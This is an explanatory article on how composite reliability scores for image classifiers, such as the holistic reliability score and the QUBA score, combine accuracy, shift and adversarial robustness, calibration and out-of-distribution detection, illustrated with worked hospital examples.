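# Composite reliability scores for image classifiers: how five measurements become one number

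## What does a composite reliability score measure, and why combine the measurements?

A composite reliability score is a single number that combines several measurements of how reliable an image classifier is. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the kinds of tumour that can appear on a brain scan. People usually compare classifiers by accuracy, the share of pictures that the program gets right. A composite score also covers other properties, typically some of these: how far accuracy drops when conditions change or when somebody tampers with the picture, how closely the program's confidence matches how often it is right, and how well it detects pictures that have nothing to do with its task. Each measurement is converted to a property score on a common scale, and the composite score is an average of the property scores.

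Suppose a hospital is choosing between two hypothetical classifiers for brain scans, Model A and Model B. On 1,000 new scans from the hospital's own scanner, Model A gets 900 right and Model B gets 840, so on accuracy alone the hospital should choose Model A. When a tester makes small changes to the same scans to cause errors, Model A gets 180 right and Model B gets 504.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
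|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new scans from the same scanner | 90% | 84% |
| Accuracy on scans from other hospitals | 72% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy under attack | 18% | 50.4% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Detection of foreign scans (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Model A leads on four of the five measurements, though only slightly on scans from other hospitals, and Model B leads by a wide margin on the other one. How much weight to give that one measurement is a judgement about the hospital and its risks, and a composite score is a way to record that judgement.

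### The five properties

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) chose these five properties after reviewing government guidance on AI. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, their study at Stanford University, they measured the properties on more than 500 models. A tumour classifier is a convenient example, and CSET, the Georgetown University policy research centre that funded the study, used it to explain the five properties to policymakers.

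- In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on new images from the same source as the training images: scans of other patients, say, from the same make of scanner.
- Distribution-shift robustness is how well accuracy holds on images of the same classes under other conditions, for instance the same tumour types on another hospital's scanner.
- Adversarial robustness is how well accuracy holds when somebody makes small changes to an image in order to cause an error, for instance retouches a scan so that the classifier misses a tumour.
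- Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the scans to which the model gives less than a 1% chance of a tumour, fewer than 1% should contain one.
- OOD detection (OOD stands for out-of-distribution) is the flagging of inputs that do not belong to the task at all, such as a tumour of a type that was absent from the training images.

Adversarial robustness depends on how much tampering the tester allows. In a bounded adversarial attack, an attacker who knows the model searches for a change to the picture that makes the model's answer wrong. The tester limits the change, for example to 3 steps per pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so that the picture's true class stays the same.

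Corso and colleagues set a limit of three steps. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for this one property, allowed 8 steps on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 4 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They define robust accuracy as the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly under every allowed change. Checking every change is in general computationally infeasible, so testers run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. That count is an upper limit on the number that would pass a check of every change, so a better attack might lower Model B's 504 but couldn't raise it.

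### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

A scan can be out-of-distribution, in the sense that the training set contained nothing quite like it, because it came from an unfamiliar scanner or because it shows an unknown tumour type. The classifier should still correctly diagnose a known tumour type scanned on an unfamiliar scanner, but it should flag an unknown tumour type for the doctor.

*COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting foreign inputs, uses the standard terms for two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of the images, P(X), changes but the classes stay the same, as when the lighting or image quality is different. In semantic shift, the distribution of the labels, P(Y), changes so much that new classes appear. The paper limits out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to semantic shift, so a detector that flags a known tumour because the scan came from a new machine has made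 a mistake.

Papers don't use the names of the measurements consistently, which matters when comparing composites. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) lists "OOD robustness" among its measurements, but it uses "OOD" to mean out-of-domain and tests models on sketches and restyled images of classes they already know, which measures distribution-shift robustness. It leaves out the detection of foreign inputs because the result depends on which detection method is attached to the model.

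The border is also blurry in medicine. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) sorted 14 medical datasets by how far they depart from a classifier's training images. For a model that tells Alzheimer's patients from healthy people on one type of MRI scan, scans from a withheld scanner counted as familiar classes under new conditions, scans with stroke lesions as foreign but similar, and heart scans as plainly foreign. CT scans of the same people were harder to place. Their labels had not changed, so strictly speaking this is a covariate shift, but Gutbrod and colleagues grouped them with the foreign inputs, since nobody should expect a model trained on MRI to read CT scans reliably.

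They go further, arguing that in medicine, flagging a scan from a new machine can be more useful than making the model classify it, since training data are often too scarce for the model to generalise well. That seems right for a hospital, but it makes a composite score harder to build, because the same flag counts as a success under one definition and a false alarm under the other.

The difficulty of the test also depends on the choice of foreign inputs. Corso and colleagues tested a wildlife-camera classifier on foreign inputs that included satellite images, lymph-node slides and random noise. None of these looks much like a wildlife-camera photo, so an unknown animal in front of the same camera would presumably be a harder test.

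### How to read the calibration error and the AUROC

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, ignores the gap's sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size. Here is Model A on its 1,000 scans, with three groups to keep the sum short:

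| Confidence group | Scans | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| Middle | 300 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Low | 100 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.05, so Model A's confidence is off by five percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in the high and middle groups and underconfident in the low group. ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group because signed differences would partly cancel, reducing the total to 0.022.

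The low group has by far the worst gap but adds little to the ECE because it is small. If those hundred doubtful scans are the ones the doctors care about, an ECE of 0.05 understates the calibration error that matters to them. A low ECE also isn't evidence of a good classifier. Corso and colleagues point out that a model can be both highly inaccurate and well calibrated. For example, a model that is right half the time and always assigns 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

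The usual measure of how well a detector identifies foreign inputs is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of foreign inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the flagging threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that the detector gives a random foreign input a higher suspicion score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

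Suppose five familiar scans have suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four foreign scans have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. There are 20 ways to pair a foreign scan with a familiar one. The two lower foreign scores are each higher than four of the familiar scores, and the two higher ones are each higher than all five, so the foreign scan has the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. The AUROC is therefore 18/20, or 0.90, which is the figure in Model A's column.

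In use, though, the hospital has to pick a threshold. If it flags every scan above 0.45, it catches all four foreign scans but also sends a doctor one familiar scan unnecessarily. If it flags only scans above 0.75, it raises no false alarms but misses two foreign scans. The AUROC is 0.90 either way. Corso and colleagues chose AUROC to avoid fixing a threshold in advance, but they concede that for a given application the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate may be the relevant figure.

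### Why anyone wants one number

A composite score is useful when different measurements rank the models differently, and when there are too many models to compare one at a time. Hesse and colleagues measured nine properties on 326 models, which produced 2,934 numbers. They combined these into the QUBA score, a weighted average that ranks the models and lets users set the weights to suit their needs.

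In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) used a composite score to choose among nine networks they had trained to sort images of cervical cells into five types. They ranked the networks by the equally weighted average of eight measurements, then averaged the predictions of the top-ranked networks and settled on a pair. Compared with the best single network, the pair's worst calibration error in any one class was 36% lower, and a measure of the errors that remain when the model may refer doubtful cases to a specialist was 43% lower. None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and all of them come from one dataset, so the evidence that the pair is a better choice than the best single network is still weak.

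Researchers can also use a single number to compare training methods. Corso and colleagues criticize the field for improving each property in isolation, often without checking the effect on the others. For example, adversarial training teaches a model using pictures altered to fool it. In their wildlife experiment, it tended to raise adversarial robustness a good deal and lower accuracy a little. Whether that counts as progress depends on how much weight each property gets, which someone has to decide. Corso and colleagues do this with their holistic reliability (HR) score, a weighted average of the five property scores.

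The law also appears to provide a reason. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the Act's "robustness" to performance under distribution shift and its "cybersecurity" to adversarial robustness, so the article covers three of the five properties. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring them.

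These duties are not yet in force. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), after this year's amendments they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also ends in August 2028, which is probably the date that applies to Model A and Model B.

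Article 15 is a good reason to measure accuracy, robustness and security on the same model, but a weaker reason to average the results. It requires an appropriate level of each, and a natural reading is that extra accuracy can't make up for a lack of security. CSET, writing about the Stanford results, warned policymakers against relying on a single test of reliability. Article 15 doesn't mention calibration or OOD detection by name. Corso and colleagues derive them from a broader demand in official guidance that an AI system fail gracefully when something unexpected happens.

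### What an average hides

A model with a property score of 0.8 on all five properties has the same average as a model with 1.0 on four of them and 0 on adversarial robustness, but the second model fails completely when someone tampers with the image.

Corso and colleagues acknowledge this when they introduce their score. They write that averaging loses detail about a model's individual characteristics, and that the resulting value is "not comprehensive" but one more tool for evaluating models. This reply is fair as long as the five property scores appear next to the average, where a reader can see the zero. It helps less when a leaderboard sorts models by the average and people read only the top of the list.

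Corso and colleagues also list fairness, interpretability and privacy as gaps in the score, though anyone who can measure them could add them. They set no thresholds for passing because acceptable failure rates vary by field. Aviation rules can require a rate as low as one in a billion per hour, while in medicine people accept far higher rates when the alternative treatment is also risky. A composite score can therefore rank Model A and Model B without showing whether either is fit for use.

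Gutbrod and colleagues raise a related objection to combining just two measurements, detection and generalisation. They built their benchmark on OpenOOD, a general benchmark with a version that tests both together by pooling familiar images with images of familiar classes under new conditions. They see value in that version but argue that analysing the two separately gives more precise insights.

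### From single tests to composites

RobustBench is a good example of how the field worked before composite scores. In an early edition, with more than 120 evaluations, the top model for CIFAR-10 classified 92.23% of ordinary pictures correctly and 66.56% under the strongest attack anyone had tried on it. The leaderboard listed both figures and ranked models by the second. Croce and colleagues also studied how robustness to attack affects calibration, OOD detection and several other properties, and found, among other things, that robust models were markedly underconfident. They did not include any of these properties in the ranking. Other groups studied calibration or fairness separately, in what Hesse and colleagues describe as parallel streams of research.

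The 2023 HR score combined five of these measurements in one formula. Later composite scores use different sets of measurements, and single-property benchmarks such as OpenMIBOOD have continued to appear.

| | Corso and colleagues | Hesse and colleagues | Albzour and Lam |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | yes | yes | yes |
| Distribution-shift robustness | yes | yes, as two measurements | no |
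| Adversarial robustness | yes | yes | no |
| Calibration | yes | yes | yes |
| OOD detection | yes | no | no |
| Also included | nothing further | balance between classes, focus on the object, reliance on shape, model size | further measures of classification, of probability estimates and of errors after referral |

The AUROC among Albzour and Lam's eight measurements describes how well the model tells the known cell types apart and does not cover foreign inputs. They also ran no attacks, so their composite would not reflect Model A's drop from 900 correct scans to 180.

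## How is the holistic reliability score calculated?

Corso and colleagues gave each of the five property scores a weight of 0.2 in all their analyses, so the last step in calculating the holistic reliability score (HR score) is to add up five numbers and divide by five. The five numbers come from these formulas:

| Property | Property score |
|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | accuracy on new images from the training source |
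| Distribution-shift robustness | shifted accuracy ÷ in-distribution accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Adversarial robustness | accuracy under attack ÷ in-distribution accuracy |
| Calibration | 1 − (average ECE ÷ 0.5) |
| OOD detection | average AUROC of four detectors |

The formulas may not have been peer reviewed. Corso and colleagues released the study as a preprint in 2023, and Corso's bibliography lists it as unpublished.

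Suppose the hospital has retrained Model A and Model B on more scans and tested them again, this time with the Stanford method. The new measurements replace the earlier ones from here on:

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Shifted accuracy, average of three shifts | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| ECE, average of four test sets (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.08 |
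| AUROC, average of four detectors | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Model A still leads on everything except accuracy under attack.

### The three image tasks

Most researchers compare image classifiers on ImageNet, but Corso and colleagues avoided it because it isn't clear that progress there carries over to other tasks. They wanted tasks of practical importance in which conditions had really changed, and they chose image classification so that they could use pre-trained models, open-source attacks and a standard measure of calibration. They took three datasets from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, partly because 234 models trained on them were already public.

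- iWildCam contains photos from automatic wildlife cameras, in 182 classes, one of which is "empty". The training photos come from 243 cameras, and the shifted photos come from other cameras: 32 for validation and 48 for testing.
- FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. The validation images fall in between, from 2013 to 2015 according to *WILDS* and from 2015 to 2016 according to Corso and colleagues.
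- Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph-node slides, with or without tumour tissue. Three hospitals supplied the training patches, a fourth the validation patches and a fifth the test patches. Hospitals stain tissue differently, which is probably the main reason their slides look different.

Each dataset therefore has two natural shifts, one in the validation set and one in the test set. Corso and colleagues added a synthetic shift by applying standard image corruptions, such as blur, at the mildest strength.

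*WILDS* used the shifted validation images to decide when to stop training the public models and which settings to keep. A third of the shift score therefore comes from images that had already influenced the choice of model, which probably raises these models' scores a little.

Researchers still use these tasks. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) tests calibration on the same three.

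### In-distribution accuracy

This property score is the share of correct answers on 1,024 held-out images, with no conversion. Model A gets 0.96 and Model B gets 0.90. (For Camelyon17, where every model was above 0.7, Corso and colleagues stretched the scale.)

Their experiments use accuracy, but their equation has the general term "performance", so a user could substitute another measure. The choice makes a large difference on iWildCam. About 35% of the photos there are empty, and a model can classify many photos correctly by recognizing empty frames and common animals. *WILDS* therefore ranks models by macro F1. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photos that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 is the plain average over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

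The ordinary baseline model in *WILDS* had these results:

| iWildCam baseline | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% | 0.95 |
| Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 0.66 |

The model's accuracy barely drops at new cameras, but its macro F1 falls by a third. Macro F1 is probably the better measure for monitoring endangered species, since those are the rare ones. Corso and colleagues used accuracy throughout, though they list subgroup accuracy among the measures that may matter for a particular task.

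### Distribution-shift robustness

To get this score, the tester divides the accuracy under each shift by the in-distribution accuracy and averages the three ratios. Model A gets 0.84 ÷ 0.96 = 0.875, and Model B gets 0.78 ÷ 0.90 = 0.867.

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy often have higher shifted accuracy too, and on iWildCam and FMoW the relationship was nearly linear. Corso and colleagues divide shifted accuracy by in-distribution accuracy to separate robustness from general performance. A ratio of 1 means that accuracy does not drop under the shift. Dividing also has side effects on how the models rank.

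The score uses several shifts because a model that performs well under one may not perform well under another. In a comparison of the public models across the two natural shifts and the synthetic one, accuracy under one shift predicted accuracy under another less well than in-distribution accuracy did.

They average the shifts instead of taking the worst because they want the top models "to do well on all three distribution shifts". That reason seems to fit the worst case better. Suppose the hospital's three shifts are scans from a second hospital, scans from a third hospital, and its own scans slightly blurred:

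| Shifted accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Second hospital | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Third hospital | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Own scans, blurred | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Average ÷ in-distribution accuracy | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| Worst ÷ in-distribution accuracy | 0.708 | 0.822 |

Model A has a slightly higher average than Model B, even though it does badly at the third hospital. If the formula used the worst case, Model B would be well ahead. But averaging prevents one unusually hard test set from determining the whole property score.

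A ratio below 1 also doesn't prove that the change of conditions confused the model, because the shifted images might simply be harder. *WILDS* discusses this problem at length. Ideally, testers would compare two models on the same shifted images, one trained on such images and one not. They rarely have enough labelled images from the new conditions to do this, so they usually test a single model on familiar images and then on shifted ones, as Corso and colleagues did.

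The difference shows up on FMoW, where *WILDS* scores models by their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. The baseline got 57.4% on images from the training years and 32.8% on later ones, a ratio of 0.57. When *WILDS* mixed later images into the training set, the model got 48.6% on later images. A model trained without them got 32.3%, which is 0.66 of that score. So part of the apparent drop is probably because later images are harder. The problem should be smaller on iWildCam, where *WILDS* assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random.

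### Adversarial robustness

Accuracy under attack also goes into the score as a ratio. Model A gets 0.10 ÷ 0.96 = 0.104, and Model B gets 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.444.

Corso and colleagues attacked 128 images per model with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard also uses. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly after all four.

- Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent. They repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that increases the model's error, and cut back any change that goes over the limit. They differ in how they measure the error.
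- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where a model's internal gradients are misleading.

Testers don't have to tune the attacks for each model, which makes results easier to compare. Corso and colleagues say their limit of 3 brightness steps is consistent with common choices for natural images.

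They attacked only in-distribution images, to keep the effect of an attack separate from the effect of changed conditions. If they had attacked scans from another hospital, a wrong answer might have been due to the attack or to the unfamiliar scanner. The score therefore doesn't measure how a classifier handles attacks under changed conditions, which a deployed system could well face.

### Calibration

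A lower ECE is better, so Corso and colleagues convert it to a calibration score by dividing it by 0.5 and subtracting the result from 1. Model A scores 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.88, and Model B scores 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 0.84.

They chose 0.5 as the maximum error because it is the ECE of a two-class classifier that is right half the time but always 100% confident, which they call a pathological case. With this maximum, each extra 0.01 of ECE lowers the property score by 0.02 and the HR score by 0.004. With a maximum of 1, both reductions would be half as large.

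The ECE in the formula is the average over four test sets, the in-distribution images and the three shifts. Corso and colleagues include the shifts because calibration often got worse under them, and they average for the same reason as before. Changed conditions therefore affect two of the five property scores. If Model A becomes both less accurate and overconfident at the third hospital, it loses points on both scores.

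The ECE depends on how the tester groups the predictions. Corso and colleagues used a software function that, according to its manual page, Lightning AI's *Calibration Error*, sorts predictions into 15 confidence groups of equal width unless the user chooses another number. They don't state how many groups they used. Fewer groups can hide errors. In the earlier worked example, a single group would have given Model A an ECE of 0.022 instead of 0.05. Two laboratories that group predictions differently can therefore get different HR scores for the same model.

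### OOD detection

The foreign images for each task come from the other two tasks, a dataset called RxRx1, and random (Gaussian) noise. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells after various genetic treatments, which Corso and colleagues used only as foreign images.

Corso and colleagues pooled several sources of foreign inputs because a tester often can't know in advance which faults will occur in use. Their examples for a self-driving car are extreme weather and sensor faults. Random noise is a crude substitute for the output of a broken sensor.

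Pooling can hide a detector's weakness on one source. If all the sources contribute the same number of images, the pooled AUROC is the average of the separate ones, which follows from the definition of the AUROC. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on three easy sources and 0.66 on a hard one gets 0.90 overall, which is Model A's figure. The hospital couldn't tell from the 0.90 that the detector does poorly on one kind of input, which might be the kind the hospital will see most.

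The four detectors work from the classifier's outputs. The classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and then uses a function called softmax to convert the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

- Max softmax uses the highest probability. A low value suggests a foreign input.
- Max logit uses the highest raw score instead.
- The energy-based detector combines the raw scores of all the classes.
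- ODIN makes a small deliberate change to the image and then takes the highest probability, because familiar and foreign images tend to react differently to such a change.

These detectors can rate the same image differently. Suppose a three-class model gives one scan logits of 10, 8 and 8, and another scan logits of 3, 1 and 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the highest probability is 0.79 for both scans, and max softmax rates them as equally familiar. Max logit gives 10 and 3, and energy gives about 10.2 and 3.2, so both rate the second scan as more suspicious.

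Corso and colleagues found that the detectors' AUROCs were correlated across models but could differ substantially, so the choice of a single detector would affect the ranking. They average the four because they hypothesize that a model that does well with several detectors has learned an internal representation suited to detection in general. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but they don't test it directly. The hospital, however, would probably run only one detector. If Model B had an AUROC of 0.95 with its best detector and 0.75 with each of the others, its average would be 0.80, even though the hospital could install the best one.

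### Adding up the scores

| Property score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.960 | 0.900 |
| Distribution-shift robustness | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.104 | 0.444 |
| Calibration | 0.880 | 0.840 |
| OOD detection | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| HR score (average) | 0.744 | 0.770 |

Model B scores 0.026 higher than Model A. Model A leads on four measurements by a total of 0.208, and Model B leads on adversarial robustness by 0.340. Dividing the difference, 0.132, by five gives the gap.

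The same formulas give HR scores of 0.740 for Model A and 0.778 for Model B when applied to the measurements from before retraining. Retraining raised both models' accuracy by six percentage points but also made them easier to attack, so Model A's HR score hardly changed and Model B's fell.

Model B's lead of 0.026 is small enough that the size of the attack test matters. If the hospital attacks only 128 scans, Model B's accuracy of 0.40 under attack has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, which is 0.019 on the HR score. If each model gets its own random draw of 128 scans, the attack test alone gives the gap between their scores a margin of about 0.022. That is only slightly smaller than Model B's lead, and the other measurements have sampling errors too. The ordinary accuracy measurement is more precise because it uses 1,024 images, which puts the margin on Model B's 0.90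 under two percentage points.

Corso and colleagues say that the weights should depend on the application, and they used equal weights for their own comparison. The hospital might well choose different ones. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* describes tampering as typically less of a concern in medical imaging than in fields such as content moderation, and Model B leads only on resistance to tampering.

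### Do the property scores really run from 0 to 1?

Corso and colleagues define every property score as a number between 0 and 1. Two of the formulas can give results outside that range.

The shift ratio goes above 1 when a model does better on shifted images than on familiar ones. This happened on iWildCam in the *WILDS* results for Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group of images the model handles worst. The models averaged 71.6% accuracy at familiar cameras and 72.7% at the new test cameras, a ratio of 1.02. The difference is small compared with the two to three points of variation between training runs. Cameras also differ in how many empty photos they take, and a set with more empty photos may be easier. At the validation cameras the same models got 60.0%, a ratio of 0.84, so their average over the three shifts would almost certainly stay below 1.

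The calibration score is negative when the average ECE is above 0.5. For example, a wildlife model that is 90% confident on average but right only 30% of the time has an ECE of at least 0.6. If its ECE averaged 0.6 over the four test sets, its calibration score would be 1 − 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = −0.2. A model that is always certain and always wrong would score −1. Averages above 0.5 are probably rare because one of the four test sets consists of familiar images, but a task with 182 classes leaves far more room for confident errors than the two-class case on which the 0.5 is based.

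The attack ratio stays within the range if the tester uses the same images to measure both accuracies. An attacker may leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack can't be higher than ordinary accuracy.

The AUROC also ranges from 0 to 1, but values below 0.5 are rare because a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5. Such a detector therefore adds 0.1 to the HR score, as much as an accuracy of 50% does.

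These ranges affect how to read the total. In an extreme case, a program could label every Camelyon17 patch tumour-free with 50% confidence, without analysing the image. It would be right half the time, because half the patches in each test set contain tumour tissue.

| Property | Possible range of the property score | Program that ignores the image |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
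| Distribution-shift robustness | 0 to above 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Calibration | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| OOD detection | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

This classifier's accuracy never drops under a shift or an attack, and its confidence matches how often it is right. Its average is 0.80, higher than the HR score of either Model A or Model B. The stretched accuracy scale that Corso and colleagues used for Camelyon17 would lower this score, but they didn't apply it to the other two datasets.

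A tester could set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, which would keep the scores in the stated range but lose some information. A model with an average ECE of 0.5 and one with 0.9 would both get 0 for calibration, although the second is far more misleading. This wouldn't change the result for the program that ignores the image, since all five of its property scores are already between 0 and 1.

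## What other ways are there to put the measurements on one scale?

The HR score takes its scale from definitions: accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and the maximum calibration error is 0.5, whatever other models exist. Other methods take the scale from a set of models, so that a property score shows how one model compares with the rest:

- Standardizing expresses a measurement as a number of standard deviations above or below the models' average. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a model and that average.
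- Min-max scaling gives the worst model 0 and the best model 1, and places the others in proportion between them.
- Ranking replaces each measurement with the model's position in the list.
- Reference-model scaling divides each measurement by that of one chosen model.

These methods share the weakness that changing the models used for comparison can reverse the order of two models whose own measurements have stayed the same.

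### The nine measurements in the QUBA score

The QUBA score puts its measurements on one scale by standardizing them. Hesse and colleagues tested 326 public models on ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and chose only tests that don't require retraining a model.

| Measurement | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly |
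| Adversarial robustness | accuracy under two attacks ÷ ordinary accuracy |
| Corruption robustness | accuracy on images with faults such as heavy compression ÷ ordinary accuracy |
| Robustness to restyled images | accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and similar images ÷ ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | combination of two error measures |
| Class balance | 1 − spread of accuracy and confidence across the classes |
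| Object focus | 1 − accuracy lost when the background comes from another class |
| Shape bias | share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict |
| Parameters (lower is better) | number of adjustable values in the network |

Testers measure shape bias by showing the model pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin and counting how often it answers "cat" rather than "elephant". Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that a high value isn't always an advantage, because some tasks depend on texture. The number of parameters is a proxy for memory use and compute. A buyer may reasonably care about it, but it doesn't measure reliability.

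OOD detection is missing because its result depends on the choice of detector, and Hesse and colleagues left out explainability for a similar reason.

A QUBA calibration figure is not comparable with a plain ECE, because it is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error (ACE). The ACE compares confidence with accuracy separately for each of the 1,000 classes. Most of those gaps are probably tiny, since a model usually gives most classes a probability near zero. For example, an ECE of 0.05 and an ACE of 0.0004 combine to 0.0045, which is also the average for the whole collection. If the hospital put Model A's ECE of 0.06 into the QUBA formula by mistake, the model would seem to be more than 20 standard deviations worse than average and would lose 3.4 points.

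### From nine measurements to one score

For each measurement, the tester subtracts the average of the model collection and divides by the standard deviation. The QUBA score is the weighted average of the nine results:

QUBA score = sum of [weight × (measurement − mean) ÷ standard deviation] ÷ sum of the weights

Hesse and colleagues reverse the sign for calibration error and number of parameters, so that a higher result is always better. They calculated the means and standard deviations once, leaving out the top and bottom 10% of models to limit the effect of extreme values, and they intend later users to keep the same values.

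By default, the three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, so together they count as much as accuracy. Object focus and shape bias have a weight of 1/2 each because both concern shortcuts, such as recognizing a cow by the grass behind it. The other four measurements have a weight of 1 each, so the weights sum to 6.

The highest-ranked model is EVA02-B/14, with a published score of 1.08. Its score breaks down as follows:

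| Measurement | EVA02-B/14 | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviations better (+) or worse (−) | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.03 | +2.67 | 1 | +0.444 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.11 | +0.18 | 1/3 | +0.010 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.23 | +1.22 | 1/3 | +0.068 |
| Restyled images | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.15 | +1.93 | 1/3 | +0.107 |
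| Calibration error | 0.0039 | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | +0.22 | 1 | +0.037 |
| Class balance | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.02 | +2.50 | 1 | +0.417 |
| Object focus | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.02 | +2.00 | 1/2 | +0.167 |
| Shape bias | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.08 | +0.38 | 1/2 | +0.031 |
| Parameters (millions) | 87 | 55 | 43 | −0.74 | 1 | −0.124 |
| Total | | | | | 6 | +1.157 |

The total is 1.16 instead of 1.08, most likely because the published constants are rounded. For example, the standard deviation of 0.02 for class balance could be from 0.015 to 0.025 before rounding, so that row could add from 0.33 to 0.56 points.

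Accuracy and class balance provide about three-quarters of the total. EVA02-B/14 is only 0.05 above average on class balance, but models differ so little on this measurement that 0.05 is two and a half standard deviations. It is 0.28 above average on corruption robustness but gets only 0.068 points for it, because this measurement has a lower weight and models differ a lot on it. In the HR score, by contrast, a gain of 0.01 in any property score counts the same.

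### The case against plain averages and mean ranks

Hesse and colleagues considered two simpler methods. They rejected a plain average of the nine measurements because the ranges are so different. With parameters counted in millions, EVA02-B/14's value of 87 would dominate its average, and its calibration error of 0.0039 would have almost no effect.

The HR score reduces this problem by converting every measurement to roughly a 0-to-1 range, but measurements with the same range can still have very different spreads. In the QUBA collection, the standard deviation is 0.23 for corruption robustness and 0.02 for class balance, though both run from 0 to 1. If a tester averaged just these two, the ranking would mostly follow corruption robustness.

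The other method was the mean rank, which is the geometric mean of a model's ranks on the individual measurements. One objection is that ranks ignore how far apart the models score. Model A leads Model B by 0.875 to 0.867 on distribution-shift robustness, and Model B leads Model A by 0.444 to 0.104 on adversarial robustness, yet each lead counts as one place. Hesse and colleagues also object that adding new models changes the ranks of old ones, so mean ranks from different papers aren't comparable.

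### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

Suppose that, for this comparison, the hospital scores distribution-shift robustness by a model's worst result across the three shifts instead of its average. Model B does better under this scoring. The hospital then adds Model C, an older classifier.

| Property score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
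| Distribution-shift robustness (worst shift) | 0.708 | 0.822 | 0.750 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.104 | 0.444 | 0.200 |
| Calibration | 0.880 | 0.840 | 0.600 |
| OOD detection | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.600 |

Model B beats Model C on everything, so Model C is no reason to change the choice between the other two. Yet it reverses their order under three of the four methods below:

| Method, with equal weights | A, without C | B, without C | A, with C | B, with C |
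|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Standard deviations from the mean of the models tested | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Plain average of the property scores | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

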